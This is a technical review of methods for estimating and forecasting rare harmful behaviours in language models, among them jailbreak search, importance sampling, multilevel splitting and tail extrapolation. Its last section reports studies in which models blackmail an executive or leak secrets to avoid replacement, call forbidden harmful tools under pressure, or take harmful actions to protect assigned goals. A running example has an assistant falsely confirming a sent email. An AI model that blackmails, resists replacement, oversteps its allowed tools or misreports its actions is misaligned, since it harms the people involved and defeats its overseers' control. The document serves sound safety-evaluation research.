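Both search methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need such an input. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its output. The last activations before the logits form a point in a 512-dimensional space, and that point alone determines whether the model outputs the target token. The acceptance region is the set of all points that make it do so.

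QLD draws 65,536 inputs from $D$ and records the point for each. It rescales the space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, then finds the direction in which the acceptance region lies closest to the average point. Every point splits into a part $a$ along this direction and a remainder $b$. QLD then combines the $a$ of every input with the $b$ of every input, which turns $n$ real points into $n^2$ synthetic ones, and reports the share that land in the acceptance region $S$:

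$$\hat r_t=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\bigr\}\Bigr|.$$

With $n=65{,}536$ there are about 4.3 billion combinations. A program can count the successful ones without checking them all, because for each $b$ the values of $a$ that work form a single interval.

Suppose the target appears only when $a$ is unusually large and $b$ is unusually favorable, and that each happens on one input in 10,000. If the two are independent, they coincide on one input in 100 million, so the 65,536 inputs almost certainly contain no such case. But they should contain six or seven inputs of each kind, which make about 43 successful combinations. Dividing by the 4.3 billion possible combinations gives one in 100 million, the correct probability.

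QLD's estimate is correct only because the example assumes independence. If large values of $a$ and favorable values of $b$ always came from the same inputs, the true rate would be one in 10,000, but QLD's estimate would still be one in 100 million. Rescaling removes the correlation between $a$ and $b$, but they can still be dependent. QLD also has no advantage when $a$ alone determines the output, because recombining the points then adds no information to the original sample.

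As a simple baseline, Wu and Hilton also fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimated the probability from its tail. They call this method Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD).

### How well the estimates matched

They scored each estimate $\hat r$ against the measured probability $r$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{r}{\hat r}-\ln\frac{r}{\hat r}-1.$$

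A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so this loss penalizes underestimation more. Estimates were often zero, which makes the loss infinite, so each method's estimates were passed through a fitted curve, $a\hat r^{\,c}+b$, before scoring. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
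|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. Both search methods did better than QLD on average. ITGIS did best on the 1-layer model and MHIS on the larger ones, which fits the idea that combinations of tokens matter more as models grow. Results varied widely between input distributions. On the 4-layer model, MHIS did better on prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", scoring 0.55 against 2.30 for ITGIS (lower is better), but ITGIS did better on random Spanish, scoring 1.66 against 2.19 for MHIS.

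These estimates are still rough. A method would score a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were nearly four times too low, or if every estimate were about eleven times too high. Wu and Hilton chose their methods using four of the distributions and got similar results when they tested the finished versions on the other four, so overfitting to the distributions is not a major worry. The fitted curve is a bigger worry because it uses the true probabilities of the other targets, and someone studying a real model wouldn't already know the rates of 255 similar behaviors.

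### From a found input to a probability

MHIS is a jailbreak search that corrects its results by weighting each input it finds. Wu and Hilton argue that any method of finding failures can be corrected the same way, as long as one can compute the weights. Computing an input's weight requires the probability that the search would generate it and its probability under $D$.

Suppose the email tester writes a program that assembles test conversations from parts, choosing each part with a stated probability, and makes the assistant always output its most likely token. Two kinds of conversation lead the assistant to claim that it has sent an email. The first combines the pasted log, the late train and the demand for one word, and the program generates it once in ten million conversations ($10^{-7}$). The second contains a request in Portuguese for another email, and the program generates it once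 in 100,000 ($10^{-5}$). The tester's search model writes the first kind in 20% of its attempts and never writes in Portuguese.

Among 1,000 attempts, about 200 are hits. Each has a weight of

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.2}=5\times10^{-7},$$

so her estimate is $200\times 5\times10^{-7}/1{,}000=10^{-7}$. That is exactly right for the trigger she found. The true total is $1.01\times10^{-5}$, about 100 times higher, and running the search for longer would only make the wrong number more precise.

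Plain sampling is a good check here, as it was for answers. If she also draws 300,000 conversations from her program, she has a 95% chance of seeing the Portuguese request, because a missed trigger that adds this much to the total is also fairly common. If none of them produces a false confirmation, she can rule out a total much above $10^{-5}$. The search gives her a lower bound and the random sample an upper bound 100 times higher. If the search missed a trigger with probability $10^{-6}$, the sample would probably miss it too, since 300,000 conversations would include it only 26% of the time, and her estimate would be 11 times too low.

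In elicitation work, one can sometimes calculate the probability that the search produces a given prompt. This is possible for Li and colleagues' investigators because they are language models. If an investigator writes 25 prompts and keeps the best, the estimate has to include all 25, because the probability of writing a prompt differs from the probability of writing it and then selecting it. Correcting for the search is harder when a program mutates prompts, because many sequences of changes can lead to the same text. MHIS avoids this problem because its acceptance rule fixes how often each input appears in the long run, whatever route the walk takes.

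The probability under $D$ is harder to get. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the input distribution. If a company used a model that imitates its customers, the weights would be exact, but the result would be the rate at which the assistant misleads simulated customers rather than real ones.

With $D(x)$ alone, the tester could only add up the probabilities of the triggering inputs she has found, and for long inputs that sum is practically zero. Importance sampling does better because each triggering input also represents similar inputs that the search could have generated but didn't.

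Some behaviors are easier to estimate than to elicit. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the model's output as random. This is why they are interested in QLD despite its worse scores. They also hope to train models to lower such estimates. With a search method, this amounts to training the model on the failures the search found, which developers already do and call adversarial training.

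### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Parulekar and Liu, at Johns Hopkins University, used the same eight distributions and three models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). They object to the fitted curve because fitting it requires the probabilities that an estimator is supposed to supply. They instead score the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also introduce an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS).

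Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. Let the score of an activation be the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the score reaches 0. For thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$, with $L_0=-\infty$,

$$\Pr(\text{score}\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(\text{score}\ge L_k\mid \text{score}\ge L_{k-1}).$$

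GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations recorded from random inputs. It sets a threshold that 40% of them pass, discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then proposes 900 small random steps for each copy, rejecting any that fall below the threshold and tending to reject those that lead to activations that are implausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary ones. The next round uses a higher threshold. If 40% survive each round, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of one in a billion. Each round involves only common events, and the method never has to find a text that triggers the output.

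The loss includes a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate:

$$\int_{r}^{\hat r}(u-r)\,(u+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,du.$$

At $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. At $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. In the averages below, Parulekar and Liu also weight the targets so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity.

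| Method | $\alpha=1.5$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | $\alpha=2$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The input-search methods, which led in 2024, now come last by a wide margin. On the rarest targets they often found no triggering input and returned zero, and there is no longer a fitted curve to hide those zeros. The size of their losses means little because it depends directly on the choice of $\varepsilon$. At $\alpha=2$, a zero estimate for a token with a probability of one in ten million gives a loss of about 300,000. Part of QLD's improvement comes from fixing a bug that Parulekar and Liu found in the public code.

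GA-AMLS beats QLD at $\alpha=1.5$, but only barely on the 2-layer model, and loses to it at $\alpha=2$. QLD tends to overestimate, more so for rarer tokens, which helps it under a loss that penalizes underestimation. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might well prefer an estimator that errs on the high side. But we know the direction of QLD's errors here only because we have the true probabilities from billions of random inputs, and the direction may differ on another model. QLD also produced some severe underestimates in this benchmark. Its average loss at $\alpha=2$ for hexadecimal strings on the 2-layer model is about 14,600, whereas an estimate 1,000 times too high has a loss of only about 6.

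Running GA-AMLS repeatedly doesn't reveal its errors. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, and the estimates for each target agreed closely. But the errors differed widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the setting. The method estimates a probability under the fitted distribution of activations, so if that distribution is wrong in its tails, every run will be wrong in the same way.

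They demonstrated this on 12 targets from the hexadecimal strings, where the method performs worst. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with the heavy-tailed distribution they normally use, compared with 11 when they used a bell curve. Both curves describe ordinary activations, but they differ in the far tails, where a sample of ordinary activations contains almost no data to fit. The walk can also reach activations that no text produces, which is a problem for QLD's synthetic points too.

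The benchmark's reference probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs, so its reference value has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with few counted hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha=1.5$. The advantage of GA-AMLS is concentrated among the rarer targets, including those with 50 to 200 hits, whose reference values are reasonably accurate. QLD did better on the 2- and 4-layer models for tokens with at least 2,000 hits, which corresponds to a probability of at least about one in two million. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster per target.

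### From one token to a conversation

The evidence comes from models with at most four layers, far smaller than any chat assistant, and from inputs made of unrelated tokens. Each behavior is a single output token, which Wu and Hilton call unrealistic because a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The behaviors people worry about usually span many tokens or several actions by an agent.

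The email example is a partial exception because the assistant's false answer is the one word "Sent." The model computes the probability of every possible next token, so if it samples its answers, the tester can find out how likely that opening is without drawing any samples. She could average this probability over many conversations, which is much more accurate than counting hits if the probability is spread fairly evenly across them. If it is near zero in almost all conversations and high in a few, she still has to find those few. She would also miss "I've emailed Dana" and every other wording.

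Wu and Hilton point out that a behavior can be defined more broadly than it seems. For example, a second model could read the target's output and answer YES if the code in it has bugs, with that YES as the event. Defining the event this way suits a search over inputs, but it is much harder to combine with QLD or GA-AMLS, which need the event to be a region in the activations at one point in the text.

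Research published in 2026 has gone a long way toward estimating rare events in full answers, but for one prompt at a time. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the target model until it often produces the event, and use the copy as the proposal distribution. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, such as whether a given token appears anywhere in a 50-token answer. They chose events like this because ordinary answers supply accurate reference values. For a token $v$ and an answer $y$ of length $L$, they add up the probability of a first appearance at each step:

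$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Pr(v\mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin y_{<\ell}].$$

The average of this value over answers equals the probability of the event, even if none of the answers contains the token. The method avoids the noisy reference values that limit the input-side benchmark. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 128 answers gave estimates that were within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs, on average. That count excludes training the copy, but even with training included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as counting.

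*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also covers whole completions of a fixed prompt. Its method makes small random changes to completions and favors those with high scores. Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events and found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applies a relative of multilevel splitting to text. The target model writes many answers in parallel. At set points, the program groups the unfinished answers by how promising the model's activations look, then copies some answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some in crowded ones. It adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total weight. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished answers that show the behavior. It is right on average however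 the answers are grouped, although poor groups make it less precise. The method needs no second model, and the target itself writes every sample. It too takes the prompt as given. Liu and colleagues describe rare-event analysis of language models as at an early stage.

Accurate rates for individual prompts don't give an accurate rate over all prompts if the sample misses the prompts that produce the behavior. Suppose the assistant gives a false confirmation 10% of the time in one kind of conversation, which makes up one in 100,000 conversations, and never does so in any other. Its rate over all conversations is then one in a million. A tester who samples 1,000 logged conversations and measures the rate for each one perfectly will still estimate zero 99% of the time.

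As of October 2026, no published method appears to estimate the probability of rare behaviors in full answers over a realistic distribution of prompts. Parulekar and Liu leave realistic prompts to future work. They suggest that their estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who extrapolate from the highest per-prompt rates in a sample. But those forecasts start from how often one prompt produces a behavior when the model samples its answers, whereas GA-AMLS estimates how often random inputs produce a behavior when the model always gives the same output for a given input.

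## Forecasting how often the behavior appears at the scale of deployment

A tester may have time to examine a thousand prompts, while a popular assistant receives many millions a day, so the worst prompt from customers will usually be worse than any in the test. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that looks ineffective after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million or so in real use. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting address this problem by steering a search toward the rare event. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the highest per-prompt rates in a small random sample to predict the highest rates in a much larger one.

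### A line through the ten highest rates

If a tester samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts and every answer is honest, she has nothing to extrapolate from. She learns more by estimating each prompt's probability of producing a dishonest answer. If several prompts reach 1%, a larger sample may well contain one with a much higher probability, but that is unlikely if the highest she finds is one in a billion.

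Let $Q(n)$ be the rate that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,p(x)\ge Q(n)\,]=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The highest rate among $n$ queries at deployment will be somewhere near $Q(n)$. Testing 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$ directly, but estimating $Q(100{,}000)$ requires extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues first convert each rate into a score, using natural logarithms:

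$$\psi(x)=-\log\bigl(-\log p(x)\bigr).$$

Rates of 0.1%, 1% and 50% have scores of −1.93, −1.53 and 0.37, respectively. Scores have no upper limit, so any point on a straight line through them converts back into a valid rate, whereas a straight line through the rates would eventually pass 100%.

They then assume that the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once $\psi$ is high enough:

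$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. Ordinary least squares on the ten highest scores in the test gives estimates of $a$ and $b$. The share above the $i$th highest of $m$ scores is usually estimated as $i/(m+1)$.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard shapes. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives this straight line. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the highest rate is a little like optimizing for longer. This is an intuition, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts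 are.

To forecast the highest rate among $n$ queries, set the share equal to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$-\log n=a\psi_n+b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}, \qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The formula printed in the article has $\log n-b$, which appears to be a sign slip, since it doesn't follow from the line before it. Substituting the correct score gives

$$-\log Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

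Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor, which is below 1.

### Forecasting the false confirmations

Suppose the email tester randomly samples 1,000 email-sending requests from the company's logs and measures the rate of false confirmations on each. The tenth highest rate is 0.1% and the highest is 1%, so about 1 request in 100 has a rate of at least 0.1%, and about 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. To simplify the arithmetic, she draws her line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten of the highest rates.

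The values of $-\log p$ are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks $-\log p$ by a third.

| Number of requests | $-\log Q(n)$ | Highest rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 26% |
| 10 million | 0.91 | 40% |

Here $a=-5.68$ and $b=-15.58$. The printed formula would give a highest rate of 98% among 1,000 requests, where she measured 1%.

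Jones and colleagues calculate three quantities from such a line. The table shows one of them, the worst-query risk, which is the highest per-prompt rate among $n$ queries. It is 13% for 100,000 queries.

The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It equals $1/n'$, where $n'$ is the number of queries at which $Q(n')=\tau$. In the example, 1 request in 51,000 has a rate above 10%, and 1 in 47 million above 50%. The behavior frequency differs from the usage rate because a request with a rate of 9% does not count toward a threshold of 10%.

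The aggregate risk is the chance that the behavior appears at least once when each of the $n$ queries gets one answer. The calculation draws a random position in the distribution for each query and assigns the query a rate $p_i$, using the measured rate for positions that the test covered and the line for rarer ones. The aggregate risk is then $1-\prod(1-p_i)$. In the tester's example, the top 1% of requests add about 0.00005 to the average rate. Even if the other 99% never produce a false confirmation, she should expect about five among 100,000 requests, and the chance of at least one is 99%.

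The average is more useful to the manager than the aggregate risk. About half of the 0.00005 average comes from requests rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the test could not measure well, but only about 4% comes from requests rarer than 1 in 100,000. An error in the line at ten million requests would therefore affect the forecast of the average much less than the forecast of the worst request.

### How accurate the forecasts were

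For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They removed queries that already contained a key word from the answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast rates for 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the rates they had measured. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

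A second group of tests used 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The per-prompt rate was the probability that the model chose that option.

The baseline method fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test, which assumes that $-\log p$ is log-normally distributed. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

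| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: highest rate | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous instructions: share above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one case | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest rate | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Throughout the table, the line did better than a bell curve fitted to all the scores, by a wide margin for the share of queries above a threshold. The bell curve's fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and a modest error in its tail produces an enormous error in the estimate of how rare the bad queries are. But the two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues averaged the model's choices over ten questions at a time.

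For dangerous instructions, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest rate. Over all the sample sizes, the figure was 72%. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average.

The line underestimated the highest rate for dangerous instructions 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the line tended to overestimate. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks, the overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

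Most of these tests used the probability of one handwritten sentence, or of a key word in it, because it can be calculated in a single pass through the model. But a model can give dangerous instructions in many other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest rate had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest rate in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3.

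They also looked at cases in which no test query had a rate above 50% but some query in the larger set did. The line predicted this 75% of the time. How far to trust such a prediction also depends on how often the line predicted a rate above 50% that never appeared, which they don't report.

### Forecasting new wordings of known requests

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast in 2026 from the probability of any harmful answer, which they could estimate cheaply with importance sampling. They took their 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with a rate of at most $\tau$, then

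$$\Pr\Bigl[\max_{i\le n}p(x_i)>\tau\Bigr]=1-F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries have a rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance ($1-0.99^{100}$) that at least one of 100 new queries does too. The forecasts came close to the results in the deployment set at a range of thresholds.

This success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the random split put some of the 25 rewordings of nearly every request in each set. The test therefore covers new wordings of familiar requests but not new requests. The deployment set was also only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. The formula uses the measured rates without fitting a tail to them, so if no evaluation query has a rate above $\tau$, then $F(\tau)=1$ and the forecast is zero for any number of queries. Forecasting rates higher than any in the test still requires the line or something like it. Angell and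 colleagues suggest feeding their per-prompt estimates into the method of Jones and colleagues.

### Forecasts that were too low on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test by applying the line to messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rate was the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest rate was too low for all eleven.

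In one case chosen to illustrate a large error, the line was fitted to 250 messages and used to forecast the highest rate among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the second set was only eight times as large. Jones and colleagues had usually extrapolated much further with smaller errors, using queries that a model had written from a single set of instructions. Real messages are more varied, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

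Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast error to several sources, including noise that affects every model in the same way. The line is fitted as if the highest of 1,000 scores were a one-in-a-thousand event. In a random sample, that score may be more or less rare, and on a logarithmic scale it is rarer on average. A line through ten points therefore tends to be a little too high when extended, which may help explain the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

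The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true tail bends away from the line. Ten points can't show reliably whether it bends, even if the line fits them well. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated how heavy the tail of toxicity scores was for a Qwen model, with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the noise seemed to make the tail much heavier, and the fit passed a statistical test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank about thirtyfold, to almost nothing. Zhou calculated that detecting even a moderate difference in tail shape takes about 1,570 scores from the tail.

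Zhou's results also give some support for a Gumbel tail. The toxicity scores, which lie between 0 and 1, appeared to have very heavy tails. After Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale, much as Jones and colleagues do with rates, the score tails for four models looked close to Gumbel or slightly lighter. But these scores were for single answers, so they are little direct evidence about the tail of per-prompt rates.

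The most dangerous error occurs when the test happens to miss a rare kind of query. Suppose 1 in 10,000 email requests is in Portuguese and the assistant falsely confirms half of those. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the tester would see no sign of the problem and her line would still give 13% as the highest rate among 100,000 requests. About ten of those 100,000 requests would be in Portuguese, with a rate of 50%. They would also double the usage rate, from 0.00005 to 0.0001.

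Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the line fits, by penalizing the forecast's error. On the WildChat messages, a version of the training that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. This can help a developer who can still change the model, but not someone who has to forecast the behavior of a model already in use. Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse guide to the behavior it is meant to measure, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

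### Errors in the measured rates

The winner's curse affects these forecasts too, because the line runs through the ten highest measured rates. Suppose all 1,000 requests have a true rate of 0.1% and the tester samples 100 answers to each. About five requests will produce two false confirmations, a measured rate of 2%, and most of the others that produce any will produce one, a measured rate of 1%. A line through the ten highest would forecast a rate of about 18% among 100,000 requests, although every request's true rate is 0.1%.

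As with a single found prompt, the tester can avoid this by fitting the line to fresh answers. Collecting enough answers to expect ten hits on every query would take ten million, but Jones and colleagues note that she can stop early on queries unlikely to be among the highest, or use importance sampling.

### Why found prompts can't go into the fit

The method requires the test queries and the deployment queries to come from the same distribution, which the tester chose when deciding which inputs were realistic. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that distribution changes. They hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but note that attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

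Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much a forecast worsens when the deployment prompts differ from the test prompts. They gave a model a secret password and scored each prompt by how likely it was to extract the password. When the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment set contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that even if two distributions are extremely close by standard overall measures, their highest scores can differ by any amount in a large enough deployment.

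The forecast requires a random sample of requests, so it can't include a prompt found by searching. The line depends on how rare each score is in the sample, and a search for prompts that work doesn't measure how rare they are. Suppose the tester adds her found prompt, with its rate of 6%, to the 1,000 random requests. It would become the highest score, and a line through it and the 0.1% point would forecast a highest rate of 63% among 100,000 requests instead of 13%. Adding the prompt assumes that one request in a thousand has a rate of at least 6%, when her original line puts it at about one in 16,000.

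If the investigator writes each prompt independently from fixed instructions, a random sample of all its prompts, including the failures, can be used to forecast what would happen if it wrote many more. The forecasts for dangerous instructions were of this kind, so they apply to an attacker who keeps drawing prompts from the same source without learning from the results. If the investigator improves as it goes, its early prompts will not represent its later ones.

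Some searches are designed to keep track of probability. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary red teaming finds extreme failures but "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into strings of tokens by a fixed rule, so its prompts follow a definite distribution. It then applies a form of multilevel splitting to whole answers, moving step by step toward, for example, longer ones. It requires only sending prompts and reading replies, and they ran it on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probabilities changed substantially when they built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, and they warn against treating these probabilities as estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment.

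Jones and colleagues explain why optimized search can mislead in either direction. It produces a false positive when it finds a case too rare to come up in practice, such as the email assistant that lies only when a pasted log, a late train and a demand for one word coincide. It can also miss the behavior by looking in the wrong place, such as by searching only in English, or by stopping at a mediocre prompt when a much better one exists. Forecasting from a random sample relies on different assumptions, and Jones and colleagues suggest weighing the two methods against each other when deciding about deployment.

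The tester can use the search to decide where to sample. If it finds that Portuguese requests are a problem, she can draw a separate random sample of Portuguese requests from the logs and measure their rates. She can then forecast these and all other requests separately, and weight each group's average rate by its share of traffic. This fixes the forecast for every rare kind of request that the search found. Both forecasts will still omit requests that the search missed and that are too rare to appear in her random sample.

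## Comparing behavior in constructed scenarios with behavior in real use

A random sample of logs can't include situations that haven't occurred yet. If a company plans to give its assistant a mailbox and let it act alone, for example, there are no logs of that product to sample. Researchers who study such cases write the situation themselves, run a model in it many times and measure how often it misbehaves. This gives a good estimate of the rate in that scenario, but researchers disagree about how well it predicts the model's behavior elsewhere.

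### Blackmail at a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acts as Alex, an AI agent that reads a company's email and can send messages without approval. It learns from the emails that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. In the main version, the model also has instructions to serve American interests, and the company is moving away from that goal. In another version, the model has no assigned goal and its replacement will have the same priorities. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model attempted blackmail.

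| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

No model attempted blackmail in a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict. The threat and the conflict therefore caused the behavior, and reading about an affair was not enough to cause it.

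Behavior depended heavily on the details of the scenario. In a related test, the model could leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goal. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. In the blackmail test, adding instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

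The scenario also left the model no honest way to keep its position. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was unreachable and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often, so their rates have the same selection bias as rates from a prompt found by search. It did not tune the prompts to other developers' models, so the 96% rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash is better evidence that the scenario elicits misbehavior from models in general.

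### Failing tools and rising pressure

In PropensityBench, where the safe tool always fails, Sehwag and colleagues put agents under pressure for much longer. They made 5,874 tests by combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, money and the threat of replacement. Each test starts with a stage without pressure, followed by up to twelve more stages that each open with a more urgent message, often from someone more senior. The agent gets up to 12 turns per stage, or up to 156 in all, and a single call to the harmful tool at any point counts as a failure.

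Under pressure, the average failure rate across models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 79.0%. Without pressure, most models had low failure rates (about 2.2% for OpenAI's o3), though Qwen 3 8B failed 57.8% of the time. When asked about the harmful tools, the models identified them as unsafe more than 99% of the time. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name, while keeping its description and warnings the same, raised o4-mini's failure rate from 15.8% to 59.3%.

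These are success-within-*k* figures. An agent with a constant chance of just under 5% of failing at each stage would fail at least once in 13 stages 46.9% of the time. The full-pressure condition also allows up to 156 turns, compared with up to 12 under no pressure, so the difference between them mixes the effects of the messages and of many more failed attempts. Sehwag and colleagues report that misuse often started as soon as the pressure did, which suggests that the messages themselves matter.

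### Making the scenario less leading

If leading details produce the behavior, removing them should lower its rate. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to get 252 conflicts in which the model must either do the harm or lose the goal. They presented the same conflicts in eight ways, ranging from a bare question with two options to a scenario where the model is an agent with an unread mailbox.

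In the simplest version, the model answers with one of two letters, and the probabilities of those letters give its preference without sampling. To test whether the letter predicts the model's action, researchers inserted one answer or the other into the conversation and told the model to act through a tool. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and 3% after the other. A choice the model has just stated therefore nearly determines what it does next.

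They next put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional stories, which made the model more likely to refuse. Their fitted line predicts that if the model has a 99.9% chance of choosing the harmful option when asked the bare question, it has about a 52% chance of choosing it in a story. The order of the conflicts changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions.

| How the model meets the conflict (94 conflicts) | Harmful choice |
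|---|---|
| Story, answer with one label | 37.5% |
| Story, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Story, answer with a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, messages open, prompt names the harmful action as the only way | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, messages open, model must work out what to do | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model must also find the messages | 2.8% |

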